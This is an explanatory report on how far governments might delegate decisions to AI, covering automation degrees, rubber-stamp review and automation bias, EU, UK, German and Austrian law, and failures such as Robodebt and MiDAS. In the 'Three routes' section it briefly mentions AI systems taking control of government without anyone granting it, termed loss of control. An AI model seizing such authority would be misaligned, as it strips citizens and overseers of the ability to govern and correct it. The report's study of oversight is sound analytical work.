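# Delegating government decisions to AI: what would count as government by AI, and how far it could go before 2050

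## Government by AI and how public decisions are made

Government by AI means that AI systems make most of the governmental decisions of a state or autonomous region, including those that set rules and priorities. Could a state or region let this happen before 2050, and how would anyone know if it had?

Under government by AI, AI systems make the decisions and people live with them. Despite the similar name, this is close to the opposite of "AI governance", which refers to the laws and institutions people use to regulate AI.

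It is hard to tell when software has taken over a government decision, because governments seldom announce it. Algorithms have for years picked tax returns for audit and ranked welfare cases, mostly under the label of "decision support", according to TRT Balkan's *A brave new world* (2025). An official's name at the foot of a letter is weak evidence that the official made the decision. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal paper on AI agents in companies and government departments, claims that these systems already perform official acts too fast, and in too great a number, for any accountable official to review each one. The paper promotes its own remedy, so its claim calls for some caution. But if the claim holds for even a few departments, the name on their letters shows only who answers for the decision.

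Government by AI can also be defined too broadly. Abiri (2026) writes in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that "AI systems already govern", giving as examples systems that rank speech, filter job applicants and triage claims. That use of "govern" is defensible, but it makes the answer to whether AI can govern a trivial yes, so a useful answer needs a narrower definition.

### Governmental decisions

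In a governmental decision, a public authority uses public power to make a choice that binds people or commits the state. Most of these decisions are small. The Council of Europe's *The Administration and You* (2024), a handbook on administrative law from the continent's main human-rights organisation, lists permission to build, a place at a local school, public housing, vehicle licences and passports. These are individual decisions, in which an authority applies existing rules to one person, firm or case.

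Rule-making, the other large class, covers decisions that set rules, budgets or priorities for many cases at once, by statute, regulation or policy. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2007)7 of the Committee of Ministers* (2007), a model code of good administration, makes a similar distinction between "generally applicable rules" and decisions "addressed solely to one or more individuals". It also allows for decisions that are neither. The route of a new bypass, for example, is not a rule, but it affects many people who never applied for anything. This report counts such a decision as rule-making because it sets a priority for a whole district.

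The two classes differ greatly in number. Property valuation in Denmark alone involves about 1.7 million administrative decisions a year, according to *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy* (Roehl and Crompvoets, 2025), a study of automated decisions in four areas of Danish policy. A change to the valuation rules is a single decision that can alter all 1.7 million.

Decisions about the national budget, the appointment of ministers and judges, and war and peace shape all of a government's more routine decisions. Handbooks of administrative law cover little of this. The Council of Europe's handbook expressly excludes court judgments, criminal investigations and an authority's internal organisation. A question about a whole state has to cover more than these handbooks do, because whoever chooses the ministers and divides the money influences most of what the ministries later do.

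### Delegation and discretion

Each person in a government makes only a small fraction of its decisions. For example, a parliament passes a law on the use of streets but lets towns issue the permits, and the town council leaves that to its licensing staff. In delegation like this, the holder of a power lets someone else exercise it within limits and keeps the right to take it back.

American courts have worked on the limits of delegation for about a century, and Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on their doctrine for guidance on AI. The paper is about using AI to help regulate AI, but the doctrine is more general. When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's action, and on questions of major importance it must delegate in very explicit terms. Caputo suggests that some areas might best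 be treated as non-delegable, and mentions the military use of autonomous AI as something that people should design, or at least closely direct.

Legislatures create agencies because the agencies will know more than they do, but this gap in knowledge also makes delegation risky. Caputo, following the literature, calls the gap information asymmetry. An agency may also drift from its purpose, through capture by an industry or through internal pressures, which is called preference divergence. An overseer who knows less than the agency may not notice the drift. Courts have coped by checking procedure. Even a judge who cannot tell whether a safety standard is correct can ask whether the agency gave its true reasons and considered the evidence on record. Caputo argues that people who delegate to AI systems face the same two problems and could borrow some of the same remedies.

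Delegation usually comes with discretion, which the Council of Europe's *Recommendation No. R (80) 2* describes as a choice "from among several legally admissible decisions". The definition has barely changed since 1980. Suppose a café owner applies for a permit to put tables on the pavement. The rules require two metres of free passage for pedestrians, which an official can check with a tape measure. They also require that the tables cause no unreasonable disturbance to neighbours, and here the official can choose to refuse, approve, or approve with a closing time of nine o'clock. But discretion has limits. The Council of Europe's handbook gives the case of a village mayor who refuses a bar licence because he owns the competing bar, which is a misuse of power even if he could lawfully have refused on other grounds.

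Officials tend to have more discretion in budget and cabinet decisions than in individual ones. A finance minister drafting a tax rate has a great deal, while a clerk applying a fixed rate has none. But the café example shows that some individual decisions also involve discretion.

### Rule-based programs, chatbots and AI agents

News reports tend to call any government software AI. For the café permit, at least, the differences are easy to see.

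A rule-based program applies conditions that people wrote beforehand. For example, it approves an application if the plan leaves two metres free and rejects it otherwise. The same input always gives the same output, and anyone who can read the conditions can explain the result. The program can't apply a phrase like "unreasonable disturbance" unless somebody first turns it into a number.

A chatbot is a program that simulates conversation. It can tell the café owner which form to fill in, and a good one can explain the noise rules in plain language, but the conversation doesn't change anything in the town's records.

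An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. An agent told to process the application might read the plan, look up earlier noise complaints, write to the upstairs neighbour, consider the reply, choose a closing time and enter the permit in the register. It may use the same model as the chatbot, but it also has tools, meaning software that lets it act on other systems, and permission to use them.

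Definitions of AI agents vary somewhat. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, call any software system an agent if it contains at least one AI model and takes actions in some environment, including one that asks for approval before every move. A narrower sense, limited to agents that act without asking each time, suits a discussion of government better because the lack of approval is what matters there. The OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* reserves "agentic AI" for several agents that divide up a complex goal and work on it over long periods with little supervision. A whole licensing department could conceivably be built that way. However, most AI agents are not fully autonomous, according to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

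Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Their example is a system that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision, so it has high autonomy even though it can do very little. Conversely, a town could buy the most capable model on the market and allow it only to summarise files. Evidence that AI could do an official's work therefore does not show that any government has let it do so, and a fully automatic decision may come from primitive software.

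### Four degrees of machine involvement

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles, and carmakers now grade driving automation by level too. Four degrees are enough for government, and the café's application could be handled at any of them.

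At the lowest degree, the system only gives the official information. It measures the free passage on the plan, finds two noise complaints from the previous summer and summarises the neighbour's three-page letter in a paragraph. The official reads this, perhaps visits the café, and then decides.

When the system recommends and a person approves, the official receives a finished draft that grants the permit, requires the tables to be brought in by nine, and gives reasons. The draft has no effect until the official signs it, and the official can change the closing time or discard the draft and start again. The decision is still legally the official's. Whether the official actually makes it depends on how closely they read the draft, which nobody can tell from the signature.

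When the system acts and a person can veto, the system's draft becomes a decision unless somebody objects. For example, an official might get a notice and have five working days to stop a permit, which the system issues on the sixth day if nobody has objected.

When the system acts alone, the café owner applies at ten in the evening and has the permit a few minutes later. No official sees the case before the permit is issued. One may see it afterwards, in the monthly statistics or because the neighbour appeals, but an appeal corrects a decision already made, and the neighbour has to file it.

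A rough way to tell the degrees of delegation apart is to ask what happens to a café owner's permit application when the official is on holiday with no replacement. If the system only informs or recommends, the application waits. If the official holds a veto, the permit is issued anyway, and if the system acts alone, the official's absence makes no difference. The big step is from requiring the official's approval to giving the official a veto, because decisions then take effect unless the official objects.

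Feng and colleagues have a finer scale, with five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It works well for office software but less well for a public authority, because they define the user as whoever issues the initial request. In the café's case that would be the café owner, whose involvement doesn't show who holds public power. The user can also be another AI system, so an agent that asks permission at every step would score low on autonomy even if a second agent granted the permission and no person were involved. For government by AI, the degree has to measure the part that people with public authority play, as the four degrees above do.

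The degrees apply to individual decisions, so one authority can work at several of them, and it would make little sense to assign a single degree to a country such as Denmark. In three of the four Danish policy areas that Roehl and Crompvoets studied, the systems make 70 to 80 percent of the decisions fully automatically (two of those three systems were still being introduced at the time). Where essential data are missing or a case calls for discretion, the system suggests the next steps and a public servant carries them out. In the fourth area, helping people back to work after long illness, public servants handle every case and speak with the people concerned fairly often.

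### Which places count

A state, in the usual legal sense, has a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. In this report, a state does not need universal recognition. Taiwan and Kosovo count because each governs a population on its territory.

An autonomous region is a territory inside a state with its own legislature or executive and powers of its own. Greenland's parliament and government run most domestic affairs, while Denmark controls defence and much of foreign policy. The Åland Islands, a Swedish-speaking archipelago that belongs to Finland, pass their own laws on education and health care. The Kurdistan Region of Iraq has a parliament, a president and armed forces. Autonomous regions are relevant here because a small government with limited powers might hand over most of its decisions to AI more easily than a large state could.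 Government by AI in a region should be judged only against the powers that the region holds, so an AI system in Åland would not need to decide on war and peace. Ordinary municipalities do not count as autonomous regions because they mostly carry out laws that others make, although the distinction is not sharp.

A company's decisions can count as government by AI only when the company exercises a state's power. The largest online platforms set rules of speech for more people than most states contain, and Abiri is right that users experience those rules as something like law. The platforms' decisions still don't count because, as Abiri also argues, no political community authorised the platforms to rule, and neat appeal procedures can't make up for that. The Council of Europe's model code treats a private body as a public authority when it exercises public prerogatives in providing a public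 service. So if a government hired a firm to award housing benefit and the firm's AI made the awards, those would be that government's decisions.

Online communities are easier to rule out because a member who dislikes a ruling can close the account. Self-declared micronations have a flag and sometimes territory. One example is Sealand, a wartime sea fort off the English coast that one family has called a principality since 1967. Sealand has almost no one to govern, so even if an AI system took over every office there, that would not help answer whether AI could govern a state.

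### Three routes

A state could put an AI system in office, giving it a post that a person would normally hold. *The AI president* (Al Lily, 2024) sorts such posts, from consultant to president, by responsibility, by voting system and by whether the AI's decisions are binding. Albania has at least given an AI system, Diella, the title of minister. A government could also choose to cede authority by moving one task after another to AI systems that hold no title, and the United Arab Emirates' plan to bring AI agents into its government is the case to examine for this route. Or AI systems could take control without anyone granting it to them, which would be an extreme form of the risk that *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes as a malfunction and calls "loss of control".

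## When the machine, not the official, makes the decision

On any of these routes, people could keep signing decisions long after they had stopped making them. To tell whether that has happened, we need to identify the effective decision-maker, the person or system whose judgement determines the outcome.

Suppose the system drafts the café owner's permit with a closing time of nine o'clock, and the official signs it. Whether the official or the system made the decision depends on what the official would have done with a different draft. If the official would also have signed a draft that said eleven, based on the same file, then the system determined the closing time and the signature only gave it legal force. If the official would have gone back to the neighbour's letter and changed eleven to nine, then the official made the decision, even though the permit matches the system's draft.

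So agreement between official and machine shows very little on its own. Officials agree with a draft when they have checked it and found it right, but also when they haven't checked it. The town's records look the same either way, so they can show whether officials are checking only when the machine is wrong.

Nobody can rerun a single permit decision to see what the official would have done, but an auditor can study an office that handles thousands of permits. If the outcomes would be about the same without the official's signature, then for practical purposes the signature no longer matters.

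### Four hundred recommendations in a day

In a hypothetical benefits office, one official reviews 400 machine recommendations in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each, with no breaks. Every recommendation is either to pay or to refuse, so overriding a wrong one produces the right result. The machine is wrong in 20 of the 400 cases. The official overrides 4 recommendations, 3 of them wrong and 1 correct.

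The outcome follows the machine in 396 cases, or 99%. A careful official with a better machine could produce the same figure, so it doesn't show that the official is a rubber stamp. If the machine made only 4 errors and the official again overrode 4 recommendations, 3 of them correctly, the override rate would still be 1%, but the official would have caught three quarters of the errors.

A high override rate does not prove that an official is exercising judgment. If 5% of recommendations were wrong, an official who reversed 40 at random would look very independent, but would on average correct 2 errors and turn 38 correct recommendations into wrong decisions.

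| | Machine errors | Overrides | Errors caught | Correct recommendations spoiled | Wrong outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The official in the example | 20 | 4 (1%) | 3 (15%) | 1 | 18 |
| Same overrides, better machine | 4 | 4 (1%) | 3 (75%) | 1 | 2 |
| Random overrides | 20 | 40 (10%) | 2 (10%) | 38 | 56 |

The share of errors caught is the better measure because it covers only the cases in which the official's judgement could have improved the outcome. It needs to be read alongside the number of correct recommendations the official overrode, since an official who overrode all 400 would catch every error but also overturn 380 correct recommendations.

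The official in the example contributed some judgment. Four random overrides would catch 0.2 errors on average, so catching 3 suggests that the official noticed something in those files. But 18 wrong decisions still went out under the official's name, 17 of them the machine's errors and one the official's own. A day of review reduced the number of wrong decisions only from 20 to 18, so the machine was the effective decision-maker for the day's work as a whole.

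The office would not know any of this, because nobody there would know which 20 recommendations were wrong. To find out, someone would have to recheck a sample slowly or slip in files with known errors. The sample would have to be fairly large, since rechecking 40 files would turn up only two errors on average. Where a decision involves discretion, there may be no error to count, because no single closing time for the café is correct. An auditor could instead give similar officials the same file with different recommendations and see how much their decisions differ.

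### Automation bias and the evidence for it

Automation bias is the tendency of people to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no alert, and a commission error is acting on wrong advice despite evidence against it. In one of Green's examples, London police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

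*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) contrasts automation bias with the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, in which people prefer human judgement even when they have clear evidence that the algorithm is more accurate. The paper cites research in which complex tasks and time pressure made people rely on a system too much, while having to answer to others for a decision reduced this bias. An official with 72 seconds per file and no one checking the results would therefore be at greater risk of relying on the system too much.

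Some of what looks like deference to machines may be deference to advice of any kind. In two experiments, participants evaluating teachers received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from a human expert. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, again regardless of who gave the advice. An official can therefore use independent judgement on some people's files and simply accept the advice on others.

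Newer work has tested language models on real court files. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. Companies that buy old debts ask the court for default judgments, which are rulings against people who never responded to the lawsuit. The assistant reports whether each file meets each of seven legal requirements and quotes the passages it relied on. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant, and gave each student 12 cases with up to ten minutes per case.

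Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, averaged across the requirements, and took about a quarter less time. The effect on the share of defects caught varied widely by type of defect. When a company asked for more than its original complaint allowed, unaided students caught 61% of the 18 defects and assisted students caught 94%. When the problem was the debtor's address, the share fell from 68% to 63% of 19 defects, a difference of one case. Assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students had judged correctly.

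The same paper found that the court missed serious defects when it reviewed requests without AI. The court's attorneys have on average four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements in a file of about 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues had trained assistants check a random sample of 92 requests, and the assistants found 6 with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. The court had rejected none of the 92 on the requirements the assistants checked, so it had caught none of the 6. By the test above, the company that filed the request was arguably the effective decision-maker in those 6 cases, so removing the AI does not guarantee that the official makes the decision.

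Evidence on judges points away from automation bias. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. The first randomised field trial covered 1,891 cases and used the Public Safety Assessment, a score built from nine factors. When judges received the score, they overrode its recommendation in 30% of cases, far more often than the official in the example, but their rates of wrongly predicting reoffending, in either direction, did not differ significantly from those in cases without the score.

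Some judges also override the algorithm better than others. In another study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, with a small sample of 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they gave weight to aggravating circumstances that it left out. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. The reviewers see no sign that judges rely too much on the scores, and cite evidence from one jurisdiction that the scores' influence declined over time.

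It is doubtful how far this carries over to a government office in 2026. Most of the scores come from old statistical formulas, and a judge who receives a number still has to work out what to do with it. A language model produces a finished decision with reasons, which is much easier for an official to sign. There is little direct evidence on officials who use such models. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on American food benefits, mentions a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped caseworkers with factual questions when its answers were accurate. That condition matters because caseworkers often can't tell quickly whether an answer is accurate.

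### Green's argument against human-oversight rules

Many governments have responded to these risks by requiring a person to oversee the machine. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and related documents that do this. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen require officials to keep their discretion, and the other seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green reads most of the research as suggesting that people can't reliably spot an algorithm's errors and usually make things worse when they override it. If so, he argues, a rule that requires oversight makes a bad system look safe enough to adopt without fixing it. A government can then end up using an algorithm it could never have defended on its own merits.

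One of Green's main examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning undermines itself, because if the score can't change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the court's worries about its errors and fairness remain.

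He also argues that oversight rules shift blame down to the people who use the system. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief and the companies that supplied the technology blamed sloppy investigative work. The officers did investigate badly, but they hadn't chosen the system, which the chief had admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, rather than letting governments run algorithms unsupervised. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and give evidence that the planned human review works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

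The first step of the argument is open to dispute. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that judges often override risk scores, so blind deference is far from universal, although the judges' overrides don't clearly help, which is closer to Green's view. Green himself cites *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* as an exception, because child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. The Los Angeles experiment also suggests that a system's design can greatly affect how well people check it.

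The most important design choice may be how a system explains itself. Caputo hopes that officials could require AI systems to give reasons, as courts require of agencies, and that techniques for inspecting a model's reasoning might eventually provide a better guarantee than any human agency can. But Green gives evidence that explanations can increase people's trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong. Worledge and colleagues add that a language model's stated reasons need not match how it reached its answer. They had their assistant quote the file instead, so that a reviewer could check the quotation against the page without trusting any account of the model's reasoning. Green also mentions a simpler remedy, in which officials write down a preliminary decision before they see the machine's.

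Another reply is that Green sometimes compares human review with an ideal. He says that if policymakers don't trust an algorithm to run without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. But without the algorithm, the decisions may fall to an overworked attorney who has four minutes per file and catches nothing. A flawed system with a mediocre reviewer could be better than that.

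None of this weakens the second step much. A rule that only requires a person in the process is satisfied whether that person catches 15% of the errors or 75%. The Los Angeles court met any such requirement and still let through all 6 seriously defective requests. Green asks for evidence that the review works before the system goes into use, which is close to asking agencies to measure the share of errors caught. That seems right even if he is too pessimistic about what they would find.

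### Where the law draws the line

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, consent and cases that other legislation authorises. Read literally, "solely" would let an authority avoid the article by having someone sign each result. Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities tries to prevent this by requiring oversight that is more than "a token gesture", from a person with the competence and authority to change the outcome. Green notes that the guidance gives no standard for judging whether a particular review meets this requirement.

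The EU Court of Justice closed part of the gap in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a bank had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that otherwise the applicant would get an explanation from neither, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the bank usually couldn't explain how the score had been produced.

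This comes close to asking who effectively makes the decision, because the court looked past the institution that sent the refusal to the output that settled it. But heavy reliance doesn't necessarily mean poor checking, since a bank that checked every score carefully and found nearly all of them sound would also follow nearly all of them. In the benefits office, the 99% figure might well count as drawing strongly on the machine, but the figure would be the same for the official who caught three quarters of the errors.

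An Australian court went almost the other way in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). A tax officer had entered details into a template for bulk letters, and the computer produced a letter telling Mr Pintarich that a lump sum, including interest, would settle his debt. He paid it. The tax office then demanded further interest and said that nobody had decided to waive it. Two of the three judges agreed, holding that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward sign of it, and here there was only the letter. The third judge dissented, warning that such a rule fits badly with a government that increasingly acts through automated systems.

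The lack of human thought triggered legal protection in the SCHUFA case, but in *Pintarich* it meant the taxpayer couldn't hold the tax office to a decision that nobody had made. A government run entirely by machines would make no decisions at all under the Australian approach, taken to its limit. Several Australian statutes avoid this by treating a computer's output as the responsible official's decision. That solves the legal problem, but it doesn't show who or what determined the outcome.

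Britain has since written meaningful review into law. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if it had no meaningful human involvement. Anyone assessing whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act also makes automated decisions easier to use. It generally permits significant ones if the person affected receives information about the decision and can comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits apply when the decision involves sensitive data, such as health records.

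In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. The proposal will change nothing unless the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopt it. Even then, it would mostly affect when automated decisions are allowed, and would leave open whether an official's review is real.

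### A prime minister with a chatbot

In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told the business newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he quite often used chatbots in his work to get a second opinion, asking, for example, what others had done or whether he should think the complete opposite. Critics objected that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT.

Under the test used here, the prime minister is still the effective decision-maker when he asks a chatbot for a second opinion, because he already has a view and can reject the alternative, much as he might with an adviser. The chatbot could still influence him a great deal, especially if its answers shape which options he considers. If he began to drop his own view whenever the chatbot's answer differed from it, he would no longer be the effective decision-maker, and people outside his office might not notice.

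A prime minister could put every question to a chatbot and always do what it recommends, as at least one candidate for office has promised to do. The prime minister would still sign the decisions and be legally responsible for them. But the chatbot would effectively be making them, because the government would have done the opposite if the chatbot had recommended it, and the prime minister would catch none of its errors. The chatbot could have this role without an official title or any tools beyond a text box.

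A prime minister who always obeys a chatbot still has the important power to choose the questions. One who asks "How should I cut taxes?" has already decided to cut them. A prime minister could also reword a question until the chatbot gave the desired answer, and would then be making the decision while appearing to follow the chatbot's advice.

Real leaders would fall somewhere between Kristersson and this imaginary figure. The measure that works for 400 benefit files works badly for them, because a prime minister makes few decisions of any one kind, and people may still disagree decades later about which were mistakes. Auditors also can't plant an error in a budget that goes to the cabinet to test whether anyone objects.

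## Ordinary digital administration and where it ends

British law has let computers decide benefit claims since 1998. Under section 2 of that year's Social Security Act, a decision may be made by an official or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". No official needs to see the case, so nobody exercises judgement when the decision is issued. Hardly anyone would say that machines govern British welfare, because people exercised that judgement earlier, when they wrote the formula the computer applies.

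Computers now make such decisions in large numbers. The Department for Work and Pensions counted 7.5 million people on Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, in January 2025. A program calculates each household's payment every month, largely from the earnings that employers report to the tax authority, which adds up to tens of millions of calculations a year. In the United States, the Internal Revenue Service processed more than 266 million returns and other forms in its 2024 fiscal year. Its computers check returns for arithmetic errors before any employee sees them, and an employee may never see them.

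German authorities began automating mass procedures in finance and social welfare in the 1960s, according to *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026), a chapter in a comparative study of automated public decisions. German legal scholars cite the traffic light as a fully automated administrative act, because a red light is a binding order to whoever faces it. The speed limits that algorithms set in real time on German motorways belong to the same legal category.

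A dispute over Universal Credit shows what people still do when a program applies the rules. Some employers pay early when payday falls on a weekend, so two monthly salaries can arrive in one assessment period. The program then cuts the benefit as if the person's income had doubled. Four single mothers took the government to court, and in June 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the minister had acted irrationally by making no exception for them. The program had applied the regulations correctly. The court could find the fault in the regulations because people had written them down, and the minister could then amend them.

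### The discretion test

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, is the best-known attempt to say which decisions a machine may make alone. It allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement (*VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, Lexmea's online edition of the act).

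A margin of judgement concerns whether the legal conditions for a decision are met, while discretion concerns the outcome. For example, an examiner has to decide whether an oral answer was adequate, and a court will largely defer to that assessment. If an authority automates a decision that required discretion or a margin of judgement, the decision is unlawful and may be void.

The test has kept full automation rare. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer name only two practical examples, notices for the broadcasting fee and motor vehicle registration. The fee rule (Gesetze Bayern, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*) repeats the ban on fully automating decisions that involve discretion or a margin of judgement. Lawmakers also kept the choice of suitable procedures for themselves, so an agency can't decide on its own that a task is simple enough to fully automate.

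But the test doesn't exclude all vague law from automation. A phrase such as "prevailing public interest" may leave the official no discretion and no margin of judgement, because a court can decide afresh what it means. Legally, the phrase then has one right answer, although nobody could program a computer to find it. Some scholars would therefore limit section 35a to simple measures, but the provision's drafting history doesn't support that reading. The phrase "unreasonable disturbance" in the café owner's case could pass the test for the same reason.

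Section 35a is a cautious rule, and other German laws are looser. The tax code allows fully automatic assessments unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. An official takes over when a risk program flags a return, a random check selects it, or the taxpayer asks for an official in a special field of the form. The risk program's criteria are secret. Bavaria's digital act of 2022 goes further and does not ban automating discretionary decisions. It does require authorities to check their algorithms regularly for appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness, and to offer advice and hearings in person.

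In ordinary digital administration, people fix the rule in advance, in enough detail that the facts of a case settle the outcome, and the program applies it. A system meets this definition if an official with the written rule and the file could reach the same decision by hand, because the program then only saves labour. Universal Credit meets it, even though the arithmetic for one household can be tedious.

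Austria's constitutional court took a similar view in 1980, when it held that an automated decision can be traced to the authority's will if the legally responsible decision-maker approved the program and the program left the computer staff no room to decide. In 1987 it added that a decision need not come from any particular person's mental process, which is nearly the opposite of the Australian ruling in *Pintarich*. But the authority must have a "determining influence" on the automated process.

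By this standard, an authority can automate discretion by exercising it beforehand. A town could decide once that all café tables within twenty metres of a bedroom window must be brought in by nine, and a program could then apply that rule to every application. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer call internal guidelines of this kind a borderline case under section 35a. Austria's 2026 draft of a general law on automated decisions accepts them more readily. According to the Austrian Parliament's explanatory notes to the draft (*Erläuterungen*), some room for choice does not in itself rule out full automation, especially where the authority can lay down in advance how it will use it.

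### When nobody wrote the rule

Suppose the town instead trains a model on 10,000 old café applications and the officials' decisions on them. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output matches the old decisions as closely as possible. The model may then refuse tables on narrow streets, on streets where neighbours often complained, or in districts that one strict official handled for twenty years. Nobody wrote down or chose the standard contained in the model's numbers, though people influenced it by choosing the training data, the target and perhaps a cut-off score. An official could no longer work out the result by hand from the town's rules.

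The Austrian drafters explain in their notes that the head of an authority can approve a rule-based system once, because the program already fixes the outcome of every possible case. Each decision is then traceable to the authority's will. They noticed that this does not follow as easily when the system uses machine learning.

Being fixed in advance can't be quite the right criterion, though, because a trained model whose numbers no longer change can also give the same output for the same input every time. Its answers are in a sense fixed before anyone applies, but no person knew the standard and adopted it. When the town retrains the model on newer data, the standard may shift again without anybody deciding to change policy.

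Officials apply unwritten standards too. A licensing office may have refused tables near the church for years without anyone remembering why, so a learned model doesn't always replace a clear human rule. But officials differ from one another, move to other jobs and can be questioned under oath about what they did. A single model applies the same unwritten standard to every applicant, which gives that standard much of the effect of a regulation.

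The Austrian draft mainly protects people by letting them opt out of automated decisions. Applicants could refuse automation at the start, and anyone who objected to an automated decision afterwards would have it cancelled and replaced by a new one from a person. These protections are strong for people who use them, but the model's standard would still apply to everyone else. The government has since sent Parliament a bill on the subject.

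Critics wanted the law to distinguish rule-based automation from large language models, the technology behind chatbots. epicenter.works, an Austrian digital-rights group, accepts full automation of clearly defined, low-risk mass procedures that follow rules. In an open letter, it objects that the bill takes too little account of the fundamentally different way large language models work. The group also points out that the bill leaves the permitted uses to regulations and does not exclude sensitive fields by statute. ÖRAK, the national association of the Austrian bar, argues in an opinion that a human being must bear final responsibility, whereas the draft attributes a decision only to "the authority".

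### Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch benefits affair

A simple program applying human-written rules can still do enormous damage. Australia's Robodebt scheme used little more than division. The welfare agency took a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. But Australian benefits depend on what someone earns in each fortnight. A man who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other half, would have an annual income of A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The program would therefore calculate A$1,000 of undeclared income for every fortnight in which he had truthfully reported none. Unless he could supply old payslips, he would get a debt notice.

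Officials designed the scheme and ministers approved it in 2015. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that government lawyers had advised in late 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. The online version began in July 2016, and from 2017 members of an appeals tribunal ruled against debts based on averaging. The department did not appeal those rulings, which kept the question out of the courts that could have settled it for everyone. The government did not stop raising debts from averages alone until November 2019, nearly five years after the legal advice and shortly before it conceded a case in the Federal Court.

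The Federal Court later put the unlawful claims at A$1.76 billion, made against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

Michigan's unemployment agency automated fraud accusations as well. Its system MiDAS, launched in October 2013, compared claims with employers' wage records and also spread earnings evenly over a period. When the figures didn't match, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If the claimant didn't reply within about ten days, the system could find fraud by default. The penalty was up to four times the disputed sum, on top of repayment, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

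The agency had set these rules with its contractors and could switch them off at any time. It ended fully automatic fraud findings in the late summer of 2015, after almost two years of use and a federal lawsuit. A state review then examined 62,784 findings. It found that 85% of the 40,195 made by the system alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had taken some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much the staff helped. But 44% is a terrible error rate for fraud accusations that staff had reviewed, and automation bias may be part of the reason.

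The Dutch childcare benefits affair did involve a learned model. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning program to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials checked the highest-scoring applications. One of the program's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data.

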